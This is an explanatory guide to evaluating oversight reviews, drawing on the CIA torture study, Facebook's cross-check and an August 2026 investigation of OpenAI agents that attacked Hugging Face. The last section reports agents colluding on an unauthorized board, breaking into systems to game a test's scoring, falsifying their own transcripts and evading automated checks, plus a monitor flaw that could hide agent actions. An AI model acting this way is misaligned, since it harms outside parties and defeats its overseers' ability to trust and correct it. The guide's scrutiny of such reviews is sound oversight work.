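Sometimes the sponsor can't find an item that the reviewers picked. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether their conclusion would change if they assumed the worst about that item. If it would, they should look for other evidence. They should also consider what the missing item suggests about the honesty of the company's managers.

### Interviews, written statements and refusals

Interviews can reveal records that aren't on any list. Reviewers should speak to staff without managers present, since few people will describe a failed test in front of the manager who left it out of the briefing. It is useful to ask staff which records they relied on for their own decisions, and what they expected to be asked for but haven't been. Managers may still guess who revealed something, so interviewing many people is safer than interviewing only the two or three who are likely to know.

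Reviewers should then ask for a written statement of completeness, in which a named official lists the systems searched, the dates covered and anything held back, and states that the reviewers have received everything else. Preparing the statement forces somebody at the sponsor to check, and if missing records are found later, the sponsor will find it harder to call the omission a misunderstanding. But the official may not know about every record, and reviewers without a legal right to the records may have no penalty to threaten if the statement is false.

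Reviewers should log each refusal or partial answer when they receive it, with the date and the exact wording of the request. Otherwise, by the end of a long review, they can easily forget that a question from the first week never got a full answer.

### The Senate committee and the CIA

The Senate Intelligence Committee had cleared staff and could issue subpoenas, but it still had great trouble establishing what the CIA had shown it. In December 2007 its members learned from The New York Times that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its early interrogations of detainees. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, assured them that written cables were "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes. Feinstein (2014) said in a speech to the Senate, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, that two of the committee's staff spent many months reading thousands of the cables and found that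 the CIA had treated detainees far more harshly than it had told the committee. Nobody could check Hayden's assurance, because the tapes no longer existed.

In March 2009 the committee, by then chaired by Dianne Feinstein, voted 14 to 1 for a full study of the detention program. It wanted the documents sent to its own offices, but Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, offered to make them available on a CIA-run computer network in a CIA building in northern Virginia. The agency's contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages more than once before the committee's staff could see it, looking for unrelated material and for documents that the president might withhold under executive privilege. The pages came without an index, so the staff asked the CIA for a search tool.

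In May 2010 the staff noticed that they could no longer open some of the documents. Feinstein said CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed technicians, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. She said about 870 documents or pages were removed in February and another 50 in May. The CIA later gave a total of 926 and said it had supplied them by mistake before checking them for privilege. It returned most of them after a White House review.

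A random sample would almost certainly have missed this. If each of the 926 was a single page, together they made up about 0.015 percent of the final total, and the staff would have had to sample about 20,000 pages for a 95 percent chance of including one. A better defense is to record every file on arrival, with a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and to keep that record where the sponsor can't reach it.

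The staff also found draft summaries that CIA employees had written for Panetta about the documents going to the committee. Feinstein said that these drafts, known as the Panetta review, acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the agency. Most of them later disappeared from the network as well. In June 2013 the CIA formally disputed parts of the committee's study. Feinstein said these included points that the drafts had conceded.

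The committee had based its findings on the underlying documents, so it didn't need the drafts to support them. The drafts did make the CIA's rebuttal less convincing, but they were unfinished because the agency had stopped work on them in early 2010 when the Justice Department began an inquiry. A fuller analysis might have reached different conclusions.

The committee may have seen the drafts only by accident. The CIA says it never meant to provide them, and Feinstein said she didn't know whether an error or a whistleblower was responsible. According to emptywheel (2015), a national security blog, the agency's inspector general found that the search tool had failed to enforce access limits from 2009 to April 2013. The committee's staff had complained in 2012 that the tool was also indexing their work.

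In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network for the drafts without asking the committee first. Soon afterward, the CIA's acting general counsel reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the detention program, and the committee's study mentioned him by name more than 1,600 times. Feinstein called his report a potential effort to intimidate her staff.

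In July 2014 the CIA Office of Inspector General concluded in *Summary of Report* (2014) that two agency lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to. It found that the accusation against the staff was based on inaccurate information. The agency's security office had also searched all the staff's emails on the network by keyword and read some of them, after John Brennan, by then the director, had ordered a halt. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders, and a CIA spokesman told the Associated Press that the employees had meant no harm, PBS reported.

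### The CIA's defense

Brennan then convened an accountability board, which rejected most of the inspector general's conclusions. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) argues that the agency had a legal duty to protect the secrets on its network and reason to suspect a breach. Everyone who logged in saw a notice that the system might be monitored and that they should expect no privacy. The CIA had searched the committee's side before, sometimes because the committee's staff had asked it to find a document. The board found that employees had wrongly reviewed five emails, none about anything substantial, and recommended no discipline.

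Its main argument was that the two sides had never signed an agreement on access. In June 2009 the committee had asked in writing that only CIA technicians have access to its drive and that they share nothing from it without permission. Panetta replied that other CIA staff would need access for tasks such as loading documents and reviewing material that the committee wanted to take away. He left the remaining security questions to the two staffs, who settled them case by case.

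The inspector general thought these letters established a common understanding, and that seems the better reading. None of the tasks Panetta listed resembles investigating what the committee's staff had read. Brennan, whose own instructions were part of the dispute, had also appointed the board. But the board was right that a signed agreement would have helped. The two sides disagreed even about the period under review. The CIA considered only records up to January 22, 2009, which excluded the Panetta review, while Feinstein said the committee's requests had no time limit.

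The board also raised a fair objection about interviews. The inspector general had accused the three technicians of a lack of candor because they didn't mention the searches when first interviewed. His investigators said they had kept their questions general to draw out broad answers. The board replied that the technicians might reasonably have thought they were answering the questions, and that nobody could tell because the investigators had kept no recording or transcript. Reviewers who plan to rely on what someone failed to mention should keep an exact record of what they asked.

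### Facebook's cross-check program

Reviewers of company programs run into similar problems, even without secret networks. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. When the company referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board in 2021, it asked for advice on how to treat the accounts of political leaders. It did not mention cross-check, a system that gave decisions about high-profile users an extra review, until the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process.

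Facebook told the Oversight Board that its cross-check program applied to a "small number of decisions." In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the program had grown to cover millions of users. The next month the board complained that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming." Facebook explained that the number seemed small to teams handling millions of decisions a day, but admitted that it should not have used the phrase. A reviewer who hears "small" or "rare" should ask for the count and the total it is part of.

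The board's complaint came with a good example of a refusal log. The board had asked 156 questions about its published decisions, and the company had answered 130, partly answered 12 and declined 14. In several cases the company refused to describe a user's past behavior because it considered that irrelevant, a reason readers can judge for themselves.

But a refusal log covers only the questions reviewers think to ask. Facebook's silence about cross-check in the Trump referral would not have counted as a refusal, and the Journal's report led the board to examine how forthcoming the company had been. Facebook then agreed to share the documents the Journal had described and to volunteer relevant background in future cases. The board said it would report on whether Facebook did volunteer that background, and such reporting is a sensible addition to a log.

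### Independence by permission

Meta also worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years. He attended meetings, including 350 online, and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and staff of the academic team. In *Independence by Permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, he concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future research. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about the reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

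The academics took no money from Meta, though the company paid for the study. They chose the methods and had the final say on interpretation, but they could not hold the raw data on individual users. Instead, they checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. This let them test whether an analysis was correct more easily than whether Meta had offered them the right data.

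Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One paper may be an example. The academics working on it had asked for data on who followed whom, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He did find that Meta's researchers readily offered suggestions about methods.

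Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed people's feeds or had them leave the platforms, which they expected to show the smallest effects. These were also the quickest to analyze, so the advice made practical sense. But many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook had little to do with political polarization.

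The study's timing also mattered. The experiments lasted about three months around a bitter election, when people are probably least likely to become less polarized. Wagner would have preferred to begin almost two years earlier and stagger the experiments, but the opportunity came only in the spring of 2020. Meta also took temporary measures to limit harmful content around the election, so the feed the academics used as a baseline may not have been typical.

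Wagner wrote in his article that "independence by permission is not independent at all," according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*. The academics replied that they had final say over the papers' conclusions, according to a news story excerpted on the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Meta also said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had been fully independent and did not answer to the company.

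Wagner agreed that the academics controlled their conclusions, so their reply doesn't address his main objection, which was about the data and the agenda. Still, "not independent at all" is too strong for studies that he called trustworthy. Independent researchers can draw honest conclusions from what they see, but they should limit those conclusions to the data and the period the company made available.

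Reviewers in this position could ask the company's staff a broader question, such as which data they would use to answer the question themselves, and request a written reply. Wagner also wanted regulations to protect company researchers who share more about how their platforms work. Neither step would help if the company declined to take part. According to an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, there was no such partnership for the 2024 election, and Meta had made its platforms harder for academics to study.

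## Judging a finished review: the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

Most readers see a review only after the bargaining over access and wording has ended. But if the reviewers describe the terms they agreed to, readers can judge how much to believe. The August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents is a good one to practice on because the investigators explained their terms and methods in unusual detail.

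The investigation concerned the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to establish what the agents did and why. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the outside investigation independent, but whether it was depends on the terms under which it was conducted.

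### What the reviewers agreed to examine

On July 29 the two sides settled on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehavior?

OpenAI asked for the last question, which was fair and produced a useful answer. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require, which means many agents could pass only by cheating. But the agreement ruled out asking how OpenAI's training had produced agents that would go to such lengths. The reviewers could therefore say that a flawed test had encouraged the cheating, but not whether OpenAI's training had made the agents prone to it. Readers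 who don't notice this omission may blame the test too much.

METR had recently published its own view of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. The first six of the agreed questions resemble ones on METR's list. Besides the origins of the behavior in training, the agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

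OpenAI also set the review period, from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the reviewers read date from July 7 or later. The company had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but the reviewers could not examine either activity. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and July 13 because it was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers' evidence supported the second explanation, but checking the first was outside the review's scope.

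As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. The reviewers couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The reviewers also couldn't query the main model, which ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the reviewers couldn't test their explanations by changing one condition, such as giving the agents only solvable tasks, and seeing whether the behavior stopped.

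### Three visits

The reviewers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits, and what they could conclude changed with each visit. Each transcript in the table records one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | Most of the relevant activity was missing |
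| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Nearly all of the relevant activity was there |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. This is a natural way to look for evidence, but it misses agents that contributed in ways nobody thought to search for. The full set of messages from the board didn't arrive until late on the last day of the first visit.

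On August 3 the reviewers asked for a broader set of data. They also offered to publish based on the data they had, as long as they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the broader set would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them back to ask questions about the existing data.

During the second visit, they measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. They judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but could find the agent that wrote the message in only three of those cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then checked about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the activity.

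The number seems to have had more effect than the earlier request. OpenAI was able to check it, and after doing so invited the reviewers back on August 12 to work with a fuller set of transcripts. This time the search was easy to understand. It returned every transcript from the test between July 7 and July 13 that mentioned the main message board, a total of 1,196, some of which the reviewers already had.

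The new transcripts also changed the findings. Before the third visit, the reviewers did not know that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. If they had published after the second visit, they would have acknowledged the gaps in their data but still missed one of their most important results.

### Checking the coverage estimates

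The reviewers then drew another 100 random messages from the larger set and had an AI system search for the source of each. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For six more, it found either an agent that had probably written the message or a program that had sent it, but not when this happened. It couldn't trace the last one.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts recorded less of that activity, a bit over 90 percent, because some transcripts stopped early and others lost stretches when the computing environment reset.

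The sample alone only just supports a figure above 95 percent, and only if the six probable matches are correct. Under the rule for random samples, one failure in 100 is consistent with up to about 4.7 percent of messages having come from agents outside the set.

A separate calculation of how much the resets had erased is harder to check. It gave 7.5 percent of the agents' running time after they found the board. The reviewers thought this was too high and settled on 3 to 4 percent, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering it. The random messages point to a similar figure, so the lower estimate is probably about right.

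Tracing messages from the board also misses any that agents sent each other elsewhere, and the reviewers knew that some agents had used other channels. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorized messages sent through the same software. The reviewers found this estimate plausible but didn't investigate it carefully.

The agents could also have tampered with the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit old messages fairly easily. The reviewers thought it unlikely that the agents had edited any, but couldn't rule it out. At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones the reviewers noticed were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

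### Letting a model judge its own kind

The three reviewers could not read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages, which the reviewers could only spot-check.

The model made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to catch. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had the case checked again in the same way, the second analysis suggested that the first might have made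 the behavior sound too worrying.

Greenblatt later wrote that the model's output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. The reviewers found no instance of the model lying to them, but said they weren't confident they would have noticed. Having another company's model reread a random sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to a competitor's model processing them.

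Using AI was still reasonable, because the alternative was to read a small fraction of the transcripts by hand and miss most of the events. But readers should treat a count of something easy to recognize, such as how many agents posted on the board, differently from a judgment about what the agents intended.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other nonpublic information, and the two sides negotiated how to describe the redactions. The reviewers state in the first-page summary that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

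That sentence is valuable, but it makes an exception for redactions marked in the text. Any important redactions would be among these, so they are worth finding. They include some of the background on how OpenAI trained and used the main model, and the method for detecting resets. One chart gives only relative numbers of resets, and the report warns that the figures may have been rounded in an undisclosed way.

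OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the reviewers could publish. Their private version quoted more than 100 excerpts, but the public one could contain only thirty. The reviewers chose the thirty they thought most important, which meant OpenAI couldn't use the limit to select the mildest quotations. They paraphrased some of the others. Curly brackets mark a paraphrase, and angle brackets show where the reviewers were unsure what the agent had meant. Readers can't check the reviewers' interpretation in a paraphrase against the agent's own words.

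Working at OpenAI's offices made some details harder to verify. The morning after the first visit, the company sent the reviewers the partial draft they had written, and the reviewers did much of the later writing elsewhere. They admit that they pieced together one quoted message after leaving and aren't sure it is fully accurate. They also say they no longer remember some of the searches they ran during the first visit.

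Between August 1 and August 21, the reviewers sent OpenAI six drafts, and the company responded with comments or redactions four times. In response to the comments, the reviewers corrected errors and made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Changes to emphasis and tone can make a report milder, and readers can't tell them apart from the factual corrections. A short list of the main changes made at OpenAI's request would have helped.

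### The footnote about future invitations

In the most revealing passage, a footnote, the authors write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and wants to avoid discouraging them from sharing information about incidents. They were aware that their work might lead AI developers to stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions."

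The worry was broader than keeping METR's own access, because the public would learn less if a harsh report persuaded every lab to investigate itself in private. But it follows the same reasoning as Thomson's "effectiveness" trap. The footnote doesn't specify which judgment calls the concern affected. It most likely affected wording and decisions about which redactions to contest, since the authors say they stand by the substance.

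Some of the findings suggest that the reviewers were willing to contradict OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the company had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring, which made the agents look more devious than they had in OpenAI's account. The reviewers could still have been more cautious about other subjects.

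### The critics and the authors' reply

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times article, calls METR's report the most comprehensive account so far but says it may not have told the full story. According to the article, OpenAI dictated the terms, let the reviewers in for only a few days, and limited them to "a single week" of a two-month incident. The official period was 18 days, but "a single week" fairly describes what the reviewers mostly studied. Wijk told the newspaper that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

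Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, who left OpenAI in 2021, rejects trade secrets as an excuse for denying access. In the institute's excerpt from the same article, she says that nuclear and aircraft companies also have intellectual property to protect, and outside experts still get access to their systems.

In *The fix isn't hard*, an opinion article in DT Next, a former OpenAI safety employee credits the company with starting the investigation and publishing the results. But the former employee regrets that nobody could find out whether there was anything the agents would not have done, such as disabling a hospital's computers. The article also says that OpenAI failed to disclose another incident when 31 members of Congress asked, and allegedly pressured employees to limit the investigation of it. OpenAI disputes the allegation of pressure. If there was another incident,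 the excluded question about a wider pattern was important.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes them as saying that, as far as they knew, the only people to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." Their investigator could compel testimony and documents, hire outside experts such as METR, and protect some confidential information by law. They would still limit each investigation to a particular incident, so someone outside OpenAI would have to decide whether this one began in July, June or May.

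The researchers themselves view the access much more favorably. They say that OpenAI was very forthcoming, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts before its own investigation had finished, and let them use its models ten times faster on the third visit than on the first. They think outsiders should be brought in early and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. An OpenAI spokesperson also pointed out that the company had invited the researchers into its offices.

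Both sides are largely right, because they make different comparisons. OpenAI did well compared with a company that investigates itself and publishes what it likes, but the reviewers had very little power compared with air crash investigators. The critics also took many of their facts about the review's limits from the reviewers, who had listed them openly. That openness is good evidence that the reviewers were honest about what they couldn't do, and somewhat weaker evidence that they reported everything they found.

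METR and Redwood carried out another review at OpenAI around the same time, under terms that allowed more access but less public disclosure. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from each group examined the company's system for monitoring its agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22. That was more than two months after the work ended, whereas the Hugging Face findings appeared ten days after the last visit. The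 reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary.

OpenAI's November agreements fill one gap left by the August investigation. Apollo Research will test the claim that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. The terms Mowshowitz quotes give Apollo relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and saved versions of models from different stages.

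### Judging one finding at a time

It would be a mistake to trust or distrust the whole investigation, because its findings rest on evidence of very different quality.

| Finding | Basis | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Messages and transcripts that largely match | High |
| About 700 joined the attack | An AI search of all the transcripts | High for the scale, lower for the exact number |
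| Most wanted to learn how the test was scored | AI labels for 100 agents, which the reviewers had no time to inspect closely | Moderate |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from humans | AI searches for something that may leave few traces | Fairly low |
| No agent erased its earlier record | AI searches, plus messages about failed attempts | Moderate, and only up to July 13 |

The fourth finding deserves the most care because it is reassuring. An earlier AI search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, which the reviewers found only through follow-up work, so such a search could easily miss other kinds of deception too. OpenAI's researchers shared the reviewers' impression and said their own monitoring had found nothing notable so far, but that work was unfinished and was done by the sponsor.

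News coverage can lose these distinctions. The reviewers found that nearly all the concealment was aimed at automated systems, such as the test's scoring, and that attempts to deceive humans were rare and mostly directed at Hugging Face. Common Dreams, however, wrote that the agents had hidden their behavior from OpenAI's human workers. It is safer to check a claim in the review itself before relying on it.

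### What a clean report is worth

A short formula gives the amount by which a clean report should lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Let *p* be the reader's estimate, before the review, that a program has some serious flaw, and let *d* be the chance that the reviewers would see and report it. If reviewers never raise false alarms, then after a clean report:

*chance of a flaw = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

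For example, if *p* is 30 percent, 300 of 1,000 programs have a serious flaw. The inside reviewer in the earlier example, whose *d* is 40 percent, exposes 120 of them. The other 180 get a clean report, and so do the 700 sound programs. Of the 880 programs with clean reports, 180 are flawed, or about 20 percent.

The table adds the outsider from the same example and a new, more candid insider.

| Reviewer | Sees | Reports, once seen | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
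|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% | 95% | 26% |
| Dependent insider | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Candid insider | 80% | 95% | 9% |

The two insiders have the same desks, documents and passwords, so descriptions of their access would be identical. Suppose an official will approve any program with less than a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw. If she mistakes the dependent insider for the candid one, she will approve a program whose real risk is 20 percent. If she thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be either, she should estimate the risk at about 15 percent and ask for more evidence.

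A second opinion from someone who sees little helps less than she might hope. Two clean reports from separate outsiders would reduce the risk to about 22 percent, still higher than after one clean report from the dependent insider.

The Hugging Face investigation's overall findings were far from clean, but the same reasoning applies to the reassuring ones. For a question outside the agreed scope, *d* is zero, so the reader's estimate shouldn't change. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the agents' behavior was part of a wider pattern should still have thought so after reading all 91 pages, unless other evidence in them changed the estimate.

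Nobody knows *d* exactly, but readers can roughly estimate it from how the reviewers worked and consider whether the reviewers' conclusion would still hold if *d* were lower than that.

### Questions to put to any review

- **Who chose the questions and the dates?** Look for important questions that the terms left out, especially ones about the sponsor's own decisions.
- **What did the reviewers ask for and not get?** A review that lists no refusals may have had full access, or its authors may have asked for very little.
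- **How did they know the records were complete?** The best answer is a check against a separate record, with the number of items that failed to match.
- **Who did the analysis?** If AI did much of it, find out which model, who made it, and how much of its work people checked.
- **Who could change the text?** See whether the reviewers could mark redactions and say how these affected their conclusions.
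- **What could the reviewers lose by being harsh?** Consider future invitations and free services as well as fees.
- **Did they contradict the sponsor on anything that mattered?** If they did, they were probably free to disagree at least on that point.
- **If the flaw existed, how likely is it that they would have found it and said so?** Ask this separately about each reassuring finding.
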